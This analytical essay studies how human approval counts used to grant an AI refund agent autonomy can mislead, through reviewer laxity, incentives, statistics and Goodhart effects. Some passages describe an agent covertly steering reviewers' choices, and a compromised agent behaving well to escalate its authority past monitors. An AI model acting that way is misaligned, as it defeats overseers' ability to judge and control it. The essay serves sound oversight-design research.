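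The experiment also made rejecting take extra work for half of the participants, who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. In signal detection terms, they seem to have applied a laxer standard while distinguishing errors from correct figures about as well as the others. A scheme that makes reviewers explain only their rejections could have the same effect.

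Other results suggest that looking harder can only help so much. Participants caught 82 per cent of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31 per cent of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. This may be why a bonus for the most accurate participants didn't help, although the researchers also suggest that £0.75 for the top tenth was too little or seemed out of reach. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), by contrast, reports that incentives significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice and improved their joint performance with the AI. It attributes much of this overreliance to set-ups that give people poor incentives to think for themselves. Accountability can presumably help mainly those reviewers who would recognise a fault but haven't bothered to look for it.

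### When others share the responsibility

People often try less hard in a group, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three came up with 75 per cent as many uses for an object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task much more like looking for the rare faulty refund.

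Skitka's second study compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring the flight. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and having a partner made no significant difference. If each member of a pair had an independent 31 per cent chance of missing an event, the pair would miss only about 0.6 of the six, and a study with this many crews would probably have detected an improvement that large. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so distraction may explain part of the result, but reviewers at work usually have other things to do as well.

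A promotion threshold spreads responsibility in a similar way. If ten reviewers contribute to the 250 approvals, each supplies about 25, and none has to feel personally responsible for granting the agent autonomy. Each may also assume that the other nine are checking properly.

No participants in these experiments were told that somebody would check their work later, but under the model, expecting a later check might lead a sensible reviewer to relax. Suppose a later check will catch half of the faulty refunds in time to recover the money. The expected loss from approving a faulty refund then falls from 19 to 9.5, and the cut-off rises from 5 to 9.5 per cent. For a refund with a 2 per cent chance of being faulty, the value of a perfect check by the first reviewer halves, from 0.38 to 0.19.

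This becomes a problem if the second reviewer reasons in the same way. Two careful reviewers who each independently catch 80 per cent of faulty refunds would together catch 96 per cent. If each relies on the other and catches only 50 per cent, they would together catch 75 per cent, less than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

People who oversee AI seem to want a clearer idea of what they are responsible for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests and then discussed what would have helped. A clear understanding of their own role and responsibilities was one of their four main requirements. Reviewers who are told only that approvals lead to autonomy still don't know whether they are supposed to vouch for the agent or just for the refund.

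In Utah, physicians could count on a colleague's second opinion when they hesitated over a renewal, but apparently not when they approved one. If physicians relax where they have support, this arrangement should have encouraged them to raise doubts. In phase two, the physician would do the later check.

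## What do audit and content moderation show about reviewers' incentives?

The person a reviewer answers to often controls the reviewer's pay, workload and job security. Auditors, who judge companies' accounts, and content moderators, who judge what people post online, both work under such pressures. Auditors also know that their verdict can change what happens to a company, and moderators have seen companies hand their work to AI, though neither job involves promoting an AI agent by counting approvals.

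### Warnings that may cause the failure they predict

An auditor checks whether a company's financial statements give a fair picture of its business. Auditing standards also require a warning, called a *going-concern opinion*, when there is "substantial doubt" that the company can stay in business for the foreseeable future (Mankins, *The ethics of going concern audit opinions through the lens of universalism*).

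A bank that reads the warning may refuse to renew the company's loan, suppliers may demand cash in advance, and a company that might have survived may run out of money. An auditor who foresees this is in a similar position to a reviewer who has read a consequence notice, because both know that a verdict meant to describe the case will also change what happens next.

Auditors also have their own reasons to withhold warnings. Citron and Taffler (2001) point out that auditors owe a duty to stockholders and society while managers set their pay, and that this conflict is sharpest in struggling companies. A client who dislikes a warning can also hire another auditor. Belgian companies must engage an audit firm for three years at a time, so *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* treats the threat of switching as potentially more credible in the third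 year than in the first two. A firm that supplies reviewers for an AI trial might face the same pressure when its contract comes up for renewal.

*Going-concern judgments* used an experimental game to test how the fear of causing a business to fail affects auditors' warnings. The auditor gave the client a forecast of the business's survival and said whether a warning would follow. The client could try to avoid the warning by switching auditors. When a warning could help cause failure, auditors gave fewer warnings and clients switched more often, particularly when the evidence predicted failure poorly. This fits the expected-value model's prediction about doubtful cases. But because clients could leave, the result doesn't show whether auditors were reluctant to harm clients or to lose them. Players also differed a good deal, with some avoiding losses and others seeking risk.

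Mankins notes that many public companies each year have received a clean audit opinion just before filing for bankruptcy. Auditors may have held back their doubts, but some companies also collapse for reasons that nobody could have seen in the accounts.

Studies disagree about whether auditors' warnings cause companies to fail. Companies that receive a warning were already more likely to fail, so a high failure rate among them is weak evidence that the warnings caused it. Suppose auditors warn 100 companies, of which 30 would have failed anyway, and the warnings push another 10 into bankruptcy. An observer who sees 40 failures may credit the auditors with predicting all of them, although the warnings caused 10. A reviewer who distrusts the refund agent and holds it at 239 approvals has a similar problem, because the agent never gets the chance to prove the reviewer wrong.

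### Checks that find nothing

Auditors can also get lower ratings for investigating a warning sign that turns out to be harmless. Suppose an auditor notices that a client's sales rose while its deliveries fell, and spends two days finding out why. Research by Brazel and colleagues (2015), summarised by IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, found that superiors reward the auditor for finding a misstatement but give a significantly lower rating if there turns out to be a reasonable explanation, even though investigating was just as sensible.

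Researchers call this the *outcome effect*. It persisted when auditors kept their superiors informed, and even when the superiors had approved the extra work. A refund reviewer might therefore still be criticized even if a manager had agreed that a case looked odd.

The outcome effect discourages checking most when faults are rare. If a suspicious refund has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, nine checks in ten will find nothing. A reviewer who loses one point of a manager's goodwill for each fruitless check must then gain nine points for each catch to break even. If the chance of a fault is 2 per cent, the reviewer must gain 49. The effect would therefore discourage checking most near promotion, when a missed fault could matter most.

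An obvious remedy, rewarding sensible checks whatever they find, can backfire. North Carolina State University (2021) describes three experiments by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer in which auditors received rewards for justified scepticism even though it added costs and uncovered no misstatement. The rewards could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks, even when they saw red flags. The researchers' explanation is that auditors find the reward better than they expected and then become averse to risk. If surprise is the problem, routine credit for reasonable checks might work better than an occasional bonus, but that would need separate testing.

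When a reviewer rejects a refund and slows a rollout, that decision can also be judged by how the refund turns out. The reviewer looks perceptive if the refund proves faulty, but has delayed the customer's money and the launch for nothing if it proves sound.

Companies can also remove a slow review altogether. In 2025, documents obtained by NPR showed that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned to have AI make risk assessments that its employees had made, including those on youth risk, violent content and AI safety (Fortune, 2025). NPR's report, carried by WYSU (2025), linked the change partly to a push to move faster against competitors. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said the process could be improved but warned that the quality of review would suffer if the company went too far. Neither report suggests that the assessors had become lenient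 to save their jobs. Still, reviewers elsewhere could reasonably conclude that working slowly puts their jobs at risk.

### What a moderator's quality score rewards

Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Quality auditors commonly check their work by judging a sample of the same posts. A moderator's score is the share of their verdicts that match the auditor's, and managers may set a minimum score.

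Scoring moderators on how often they agree with an auditor rewards them for predicting the auditor's decisions. A moderator who thinks a post is harmful but expects the auditor to allow it scores better by allowing it. The score also counts every mismatch equally, so careless work can score well when violations are rare.

In the earlier refund example, the careful reviewer faces 10 faulty refunds in 100 and rejects 8 of them along with 9 sound ones. An auditor who is always right would agree with 89 of those verdicts, giving the reviewer a score of 89. A reviewer who approves all 100 without reading them would score 90. Yet if a sound approval earns the shop 1 and a faulty one costs it 19, the careful reviewer gains the shop 43, while approving everything loses it 100. If only 2 refunds in 100 are faulty, approving everything scores 98 and the careful reviewer scores about 90.

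An operator could partly fix this by weighting missed faults more heavily in the score, or by auditing more of the cases it already suspects. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes payment and monitoring schemes for people who label data with an AI's help, and urges firms that adopt the schemes to pay fairly and be open about their policies.

Agreement between reviewers means even less when the AI has influenced all their answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective questions, some after seeing an AI's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their answers towards the AI's, but didn't make them faster. The AI then scored much better against those answers than against answers from people who had worked without it. A moderator and an auditor who both see the AI's suggestion may therefore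 agree mainly because both were influenced by it.

### When moderators' decisions train their replacements

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps once the systems "consistently perform better than our current methods". In one early test, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Meta also said it would rely less on outside vendors. These had included companies like Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

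heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Meta's moderation models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. The models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta expected AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

Under Meta's rule, the AI only has to outperform the human moderators. Moderators who fear for their jobs might spoil some of the training data by working carelessly, but they would also make the AI's test easier by lowering the standard it has to beat. If the rule were instead based on a count or rate of approvals, a hostile reviewer could hold the agent back just by rejecting its work.

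Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well the change has gone. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the Guardian the AI missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts it should have left up. Some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size. Meta replied that its systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 per cent more violations. Both accounts could be true, since the average can improve while moderation in some languages gets worse.

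Moderators' jobs are under threat. Covalen, an Irish company that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, announced in April 2026 that about 700 jobs in Dublin were at risk, on top of 300 redundancies in late 2025, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2026). In the Irish Examiner article *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*, a former AI trainer said such workers are training bots that will "eventually take your job".

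TikTok has made similar cuts. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety. TikTok says automated detection accounted for more than 97 per cent of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful videos the software missed. None of these reports measures whether moderators changed their verdicts as the cuts approached.

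### Do people hold back when they are training a replacement?

The best evidence comes from an experiment on data sharing in *Labor as Capital* (2025). Cullen, Li and Li recruited 1,039 employed people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Everyone watched a short video about what AI can do at work. In the video, a randomly chosen group was also told that employers can train such systems on records of what their workers do.

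People who heard about the training said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to leave their work undocumented. Some differences were small. For example, among people who kept useful work information in private messages or their own AI prompts, those who heard about the training were about 6 per cent less willing to share any of it with their employer.

Many participants earned extra money from surveys, so an AI that could answer surveys might reduce their income. In a later version of the study with 971 people, 41 per cent of those who had heard about AI training refused to share their survey answers for a $10 bonus, compared with 25 per cent of the others, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. The $10 they gave up was much more than the few cents that people gave up to teach an AI fairness in the ultimatum game.

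But these participants could legitimately and openly refuse to share data. A reviewer who rejects a sound refund to protect their job gives a false verdict and denies a customer money they are owed. Many people who would withhold data might never do that. A quarter of the comparison group also refused the $10, so fear of replacement is not the only reason to withhold data.

Cullen and colleagues explain the withholding with a model of a firm that bargains with its workers over two periods. The firm trains an AI on what workers reveal in the first period. In the second, it can use the AI if it can't agree with a worker, so wages are lower. Workers who foresee this reveal less in the first period, which reduces output and makes the AI worse. In some cases even the firm would do better if it promised not to train the AI on its workers' data.

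In the model, workers' contributions are substitutes, so one person's data weakens the bargaining position of the rest. A count of approvals is an extreme case, because every reviewer's approval counts the same. If one of ten reviewers resists but the other nine keep approving, the resistance won't save anyone's job.

Reviewers may also resist by withholding what they know, which is harder to notice than rejecting sound work. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that a firm can log a worker's correction and use it to improve a shared AI, and cites research in which workers withhold knowledge they expect others to use against them. A refund reviewer could give an honest verdict but leave the explanation box blank. The approval rate wouldn't change, but the agent would learn less from its mistakes. Similarly, *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) predicts on theoretical grounds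 that workers who train an AI version of themselves will give up some improvement in their own output to protect their bargaining power.

Workers sometimes resist openly instead. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reports that Meta drafted elite engineers to label data, and that staff came to call the unit "the gulag". One employee hijacked a company-wide livestream to insult an executive. The staff's anger may have had more to do with status than with fear of replacement, and there is no measure of whether their labels got worse.

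A milder possibility is that reviewers try less hard. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* reports that workers who saw AI as a complement to their work had increased their effort since its arrival, while those who saw it as a substitute had not, though this may partly reflect the kinds of jobs each group had. Brookings describes an experiment with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands, in which people found work less meaningful and put in less effort when they thought an AI had done the creative part. Reviewers who already feel they are tidying up after a machine seem unlikely to try harder when told that this task will soon disappear too.

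Better evidence may come from *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), a field experiment at a large consulting firm whose employees can create and train AI agents to work beside them. It began in July 2026 and should run until July 2027.

### Three reviewers and their reasons

An employee who fears replacement has the most obvious reason to reject. Suppose losing the job would feel 500 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one refund. If each of the 250 approvals carried an equal share of that loss, approving a refund would feel twice as bad as wrongly rejecting one, so under the model the employee would reject everything.

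Under a simple count, a rejection postpones the promotion by only one case, or about ten minutes for a team that handles 50 refunds a day. Even if the whole team halved its approvals, the trial would only lengthen from about six working days to twelve. Under a 95 per cent rule, though, two or three determined reviewers could stop the promotion with 13 rejections in 250 cases. If reviewers also receive a quality score, they would have to reject doubtful refunds, because an auditor will notice if they reject clearly sound ones.

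Employees may also reject the AI's work to look useful. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see their reliance. Their own first answers were no more accurate, so their performance fell. A reviewer whose manager can see how often they agree with the agent might likewise report a few faults that don't exist.

Contractors paid per case have a different incentive. At 50 cents a refund, someone who reads each file for three minutes makes $10 an hour, while someone who approves every refund after 30 seconds makes $60. Promotion would end the work, but rejecting a refund brings only one more case, worth 50 cents, which may go to somebody else. Contractors therefore gain far more by working quickly than by rejecting refunds to delay promotion. Speed can also favour rejection, however. A moderator paid per post, who can delete a post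 at a glance but has to read it through before keeping it, has an incentive to delete.

Contractors sometimes take shortcuts. Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several people who helped train OpenAI's models lost their contracts for using AI tools in the work. Agencies that managed more than 10,000 contractors were auditing them for such shortcuts. The article doesn't show that per-case fees caused the shortcuts.

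An overloaded expert, such as a physician with a queue of routine renewals or a senior developer with a backlog of code, wants the agent to succeed and may see less review as a relief rather than a threat. This reviewer has two reasons to approve doubtful cases: to finish today's work and to have less of it next month. Only the first has any experimental support. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants rejected fewer of an AI's figures when rejecting took extra typing. The study's main findings held after the researchers excluded participants who gave the same answer to all ten items. Telling reviewers that their approvals grant autonomy would add the prospect of lasting relief, but if autonomy depends on a simple count of approvals, an extra approval brings that relief only ten minutes closer.

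The table lists the direction in which each incentive should push approvals. The last column shows whether anyone has measured the effect in these or similar tasks.

| Incentive | Expected effect on approvals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A negative verdict may harm the client or lose the business | More | Measured in an audit game, where auditors gave fewer warnings |
| Managers mark down checks that find nothing | More, with less checking | Partial: superiors gave lower ratings, but the effect on approvals is unmeasured |
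| The reviewer's score depends on agreement with an auditor | More, if faults are rare | Arithmetic only |
| Rejecting takes extra work | More | Measured, but weak |
| The reviewer earns a fee for each case | More, if approving is quicker | No direct evidence |
| The reviewer wants less to review in future | More | No direct evidence |
| The reviewer's employer sells the agent | More | No direct evidence |
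| The reviewer fears replacement | Fewer | Indirect: workers withheld data, but nobody tested their verdicts |
| An evaluator can see how often the reviewer relies on the AI | Fewer | Measured for accepting an AI's advice |

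## How much does a record of approvals prove once it counts toward autonomy?

Most of those incentives lead reviewers to approve more, but a manager deciding whether to give the refund agent more autonomy may see only the total number of approvals. The manager needs to know the agent's error rate, and even an unbroken run of approvals only loosely limits how high that rate could be.

### What 250 clean cases can show

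Assume at first that reviewers catch every fault. If each refund independently has a chance p of being faulty, the chance that n refunds in a row are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a fault rate of 5 per cent, a clean run of 250 would happen about three times in a million. At 1 per cent, it would happen about 8 times in 100. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the fault rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

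(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the *rule of three*. For 250 clean refunds, it gives an upper limit of 1.2 per cent on the error rate, with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't rule out an agent that averages three mistakes in 250 refunds.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. But a report of no complications is only as convincing as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

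Vets have a formula for imperfect searches, because they have to show that a herd or country is free from an infection with tests that miss some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the methods for doing this, give the chance of finding at least one case. If a share p of the animals are infected and the test detects a share s of those, each animal has a chance ps of testing positive, and the chance of at least one positive among n animals is

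1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving as before gives p ≈ 3/(ns). For reviewers, s is the detection rate.

| Faulty refunds that reviewers catch | Upper limit on the fault rate after 250 clean approvals | Clean approvals needed for a limit of 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 250 |
| 60% | 2% | 417 |
| 30% | 4% | 833 |
| None | No limit | No number is enough |

A detection rate of 30 per cent is plausible. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials in which scientific peer reviewers looked for major errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. In *Bias in the Loop*, people caught a similar share of the hardest kind of error.

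The detection rate also depends on effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that AI models reviewing drafts by other AIs caught 32 per cent of planted errors with one lookup per draft, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine. A clean run of 250 approvals would therefore mean a fault rate of no more than 3.8, 2.5 or 1.2 per cent respectively, but the approvals would look identical in the record.

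When mistakes are serious, even a long record of approvals may not be enough evidence. If a faulty payment lost 1,000 times what a sound one gained, an agent would need a fault rate below about 0.1 per cent to be worth running unchecked. Showing that the rate is this low would take 3,000 clean cases with perfect reviewers and 10,000 with reviewers who catch 30 per cent of faults. Jarmak concludes that if a deployment can't supply enough cases to rule out a rare, serious failure, its local record can't justify wider autonomy for that action, however clean the record is. Jarmak adds that the record describes the reviewer and the agent together, in one configuration, so the question has to be asked again if the model or its instructions change.

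### How the record can improve when the agent doesn't

Suppose 3 per cent of the agent's refunds are faulty, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of these and never reject a sound refund. They reject 1.8 per cent of refunds and approve 98.2 per cent. If being told that approvals count toward the agent's autonomy leads them to relax and catch only 30 per cent, they approve 99.1 per cent. The agent has not changed, but its approval rate now exceeds a 99 per cent threshold for autonomy. No experiment has shown that such a notice halves detection, so these figures only illustrate what could happen.

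More generally, if f is the fault rate and r is the share of sound refunds that reviewers reject,

approval rate = 1 − fs − (1 − f)r

| Agent's fault rate (f) | Faults caught (s) | Sound refunds rejected (r) | Approval rate | Faulty refunds approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 0% | 98.2% | 12 |
| 3% | 30% | 0% | 99.1% | 21 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 97.6% | 0.5 |

Chance makes the result slightly less clear-cut at a real threshold. Legion Health's second pass mark in Utah requires more than 99 per cent agreement over 1,000 requests, which allows at most nine disagreements. If reviewers disagreed only when they caught a fault, the agent with a 3 per cent fault rate would have about a 59 per cent chance of passing with the laxer reviewers and less than a 2 per cent chance with the more careful ones.

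The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. The notice has made reviewers strict, so they catch nearly every fault but also reject some sound refunds. This agent makes a sixth as many mistakes as the other one but ends up with a worse record. The careful reviewer in this report's first example rejected 9 of 90 sound refunds. With reviewers like that, even a faultless agent would have only 90 per cent of its refunds approved.

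Excessive strictness is easier to correct than excessive leniency. Vets normally investigate every positive test until they confirm it or rule it out, which is why Meletis and colleagues' formula can ignore false alarms. Similarly, an operator can ask someone to re-examine the few rejections, but finding missed faults means rechecking hundreds of approved refunds.

### When the approval rate becomes a target

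According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. When an agent's promotion depends on its approval rate, everyone who wants the agent promoted has a reason to raise that rate, and improving the agent is usually the slowest way to do so. Reviewers can raise it by reading less, and managers can raise it by giving the agent the simplest refunds during the trial. Reviewers who oppose promotion can lower it by rejecting sound refunds.

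A record of approvals is still some evidence once it counts toward autonomy. School principals' official ratings in Florida still reflected how well teachers taught, even though teachers could lose their jobs because of them. But an approval rate of 99 per cent is weaker evidence if people were aiming for that number.

A more elaborate rule doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an agent should gain autonomy in a skill only if people rarely correct its work and do so less often than they did three evaluation periods earlier. A person must also authorise the promotion, and if a validated scoring tool is available, enough of the agent's outputs must pass it.

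An agent could meet both conditions on corrections without improving if its reviewer gradually lost interest. If the reviewer's detection rate fell from 60 to 30 per cent while the agent's fault rate stayed at 3 per cent, the correction rate would halve from 1.8 to 0.9 per cent. An agent that had never needed a correction would fail the first condition, because its correction rate couldn't fall any further. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement, partly with planted errors.

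### What else to record

A reviewer's edits can reveal problems that the approval rate doesn't show. In an example from Jarmak, a reviewer approves every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting its time range or the customer whose data it searches. The approval rate is 100 per cent, yet the agent would make serious mistakes if left alone. The record should therefore include what the reviewer changed, since fixing punctuation is very different from changing which system an action affects. It should also include proposals that reviewers rejected or never answered, because leaving them out makes the agent look better.

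Later reversals and incidents can expose faults that the reviewer missed. In the earlier example, reviewers who caught 60 per cent of faults approved 12 faulty refunds in 1,000, and those who caught 30 per cent approved 21. If half of these were later discovered, the shop would reverse about 6 and 10 refunds respectively. Approvals and reversals would rise together, a combination that Jarmak treats as an argument against promotion. The shop would have to link late discoveries to the original approvals, or it would keep counting those approvals as successes. It would also have to search for faulty refunds itself, because customers rarely report money they weren't owed.

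Results should be reported separately for each type of action. Suppose only 10 of the 250 clean refunds were for more than $500. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26 per cent on the fault rate for large refunds, even with perfect reviewers. Hsu and colleagues divide agents' actions into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to reverse. For example, drafting an email for a person to check is fully reversible, unlike releasing a payment.

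*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. A trading agent might qualify to make small trades in a few easily sold assets, but not to borrow or transfer funds. The proposal allows for minimum observation periods, evidence from several sources, and faster demotion than promotion.

A single trust score loses these distinctions. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates an agent's readiness for authority as

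0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

with each quantity between 0 and 1. With these weights, a rise of 0.2 in trust cancels out a rise of 0.5 in risk. The weights are design choices that nobody has calibrated against real outcomes. If trust came mainly from approvals, lenient reviewers could make a risky agent appear ready.

### A ceiling that no record can raise

Zhang and Zhang argue that a record, however good, should never raise the limit that the user initially sets on an agent's authority. If B is the set of effects that the user has agreed to and P is the set that the agent's record would justify, the agent is allowed only the effects in both sets, P ∩ B. A refund agent might start with refunds of up to $20 and earn permission to issue up to $100, but no number of approvals would let it refund $500 or change a customer's bank details unless the user made a new grant.

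Their argument rests on a difference between competence and security. A run of 250 sound refunds is evidence that the agent handles ordinary requests well, but only weak evidence that it would resist *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions to the AI in material it reads, such as a customer's message. The agent also helps produce its own record, because the outcomes and test results often come from the same sessions that earn it more authority. If the record could raise the ceiling step by step, an attacker who controlled the agent might raise it too, by making the agent behave well for long enough. The operator could then guarantee only that the agent would stay within the highest limit it could ever reach, not within its current one. With a fixed ceiling, a misleading record can at most bring the agent up to a limit the user has already accepted.

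Outside evidence matters below the ceiling. To be sure that a compromised agent can't reach even the $100 limit, an operator must base promotion on something the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit or a person's countersignature.

People give the approvals, but the agent can influence them, because it decides what to propose and often writes the summary that the reviewer reads. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent was covertly favouring 86 per cent of the time, though it doesn't report how often people would have chosen that option anyway. A reviewer who approves a $60 refund is also not deciding to trust the agent with more. A separate decision about whether to promote the agent, made by someone who has seen an audit as well as the number of approvals, would be closer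 to what Zhang and Zhang have in mind.

Zhang and Zhang's paper offers proofs but no measurements, and the guarantee holds only if software that the agent can't alter checks every action with protected effects. They concede that choosing the ceiling is difficult, since a high one offers little protection and a low one interrupts useful work. The ceiling forces somebody to decide deliberately on a new grant, but that person will probably consult the same approval record, which the ceiling doesn't improve.

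Jarmak similarly concludes that people should always have to give permission for irreversible actions with widespread effects. Under Jarmak's own policy, an agent may restart a service without asking but must get confirmation every time before deleting a branch of code.

### Why not review everything?

Reviewing every action takes a lot of labour and is already impossible at some companies, so these weaknesses don't make universal review the safe choice. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week, of which people review about 50. If each review took five minutes, reading only the flagged transcripts would occupy about 200 full-time staff. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so reading every transcript would take at least 100,000 people. Waiting for people also delays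 the work, since Anthropic's Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time idle until someone responds. Pistillo and colleagues present the small number of reviews as a danger, and note that nobody has published a test of how well the human reviewers behind the monitors perform.

Full checking may also take more time than it saves when faults are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, a full check of a draft took 27 minutes and an error that got through took up 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error. A clean run of 250 would put the fault rate below that figure even if reviewers caught only 30 per cent of faults. With those times, a fairly weak record could justify less review, provided the reviewers hadn't stopped looking altogether.

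Universal review also tends to get worse with time. Approval rates among people reviewing AI-written code on GitHub rose as their comments became shorter, although the code may also have improved. Hsu and colleagues argue that people who monitor a competent system become slow and disengaged. They argue that an agent that works without human approval may be safer than one that relies on such a person to step in, provided it is well designed, its software blocks forbidden actions, and it has a tested way to stop safely. On this view, earned autonomy should be compared with the review that tired people actually do.

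Reviewers could catch more faults if they did less routine review. Suppose they skim 1,000 refunds, 30 of them faulty, and catch 30 per cent of the faulty ones, or 9. If the agent instead handles most refunds alone and sends people the 200 riskiest, including 20 of the faulty ones, reviewers have more time for each and might catch 80 per cent of those 20, or 16. *Soei* divides work in a similar way at one of its middle levels, where a coding agent hands back finished work and people review only the claims that remain unverified or in dispute.

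The advantage disappears if the operator can't tell which refunds are risky. A random sample of 200 would contain about 6 faulty refunds, and the same reviewers would catch about 5 of them, fewer than they caught by skimming everything.

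## Should reviewers be told, and how could the effect be tested?

An operator that keeps human approval, whether for every refund or only the riskiest ones, must decide how much to tell reviewers about what their approvals lead to. It could explain all of the scheme, part of it, or none of it.

### The case for telling

Reviewers share responsibility for what the agent does after promotion, and it seems unfair to hold them to that if nobody told them their approvals could lead to it. Suppose the refund agent qualifies at 250 approvals and then pays thousands of dollars to fraudsters. A reviewer who thought each approval settled only one refund could reasonably complain that the operator had used those approvals for another purpose. If the promotion also threatens the reviewer's job, they have a personal interest in knowing about it.

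Reviewers who aren't told that their approvals grant autonomy will probably find out anyway, because colleagues talk, managers announce launch dates, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic is public. They would find out at different times and might hear different versions. A manager then couldn't tell which verdicts came from reviewers who knew.

People also can't weigh stakes they don't know about. Jarmak describes research in which people were more engaged in checking an AI's work when the consequences of an error were more salient or when checking took less effort. But Jarmak adds that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions apply to agents that act on their own. In the expected-value model, knowing about the promotion makes checking more worthwhile mainly for reviewers who haven't made up their minds about the agent.

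### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly require a consequence notice. Its human oversight rules, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, cover "high-risk" AI systems and don't mention what overseers' approvals might lead to. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

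Oversight measures must still match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so a high-risk system that stops needing approval after 250 cases would presumably need different oversight from then on. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since the category mainly covers safety-related products and sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice.

These rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set those dates, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, one of the standards had come out and the rest were still in development.

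Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the company that provides the system, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses it. A promotion threshold illustrates this mismatch, because the shop would usually choose it, not the company that built the agent. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias distorted a decision, someone has to know what the unbiased decision would have been, and often nobody does. Planted errors would solve this in at least some cases, because the operator knows they should be rejected.

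### What assessors do when they know too much

The main argument against telling reviewers that their approvals grant autonomy is that their decision on one refund shouldn't depend on whether they think the agent deserves more autonomy. Clinical trials provide the best evidence of how far an assessor's knowledge can shift results. In many trials, an assessor judges whether a patient got better, for example whether a wound healed. A *blinded* assessor does this without knowing which treatment the patient received.

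*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes required considerable judgment. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio in the treatment's favour by 36 per cent (95% interval 4 to 57). If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut failures from 50 to 44 per cent, an exaggeration of this size would make it appear to cut them from 50 to 33 per cent.

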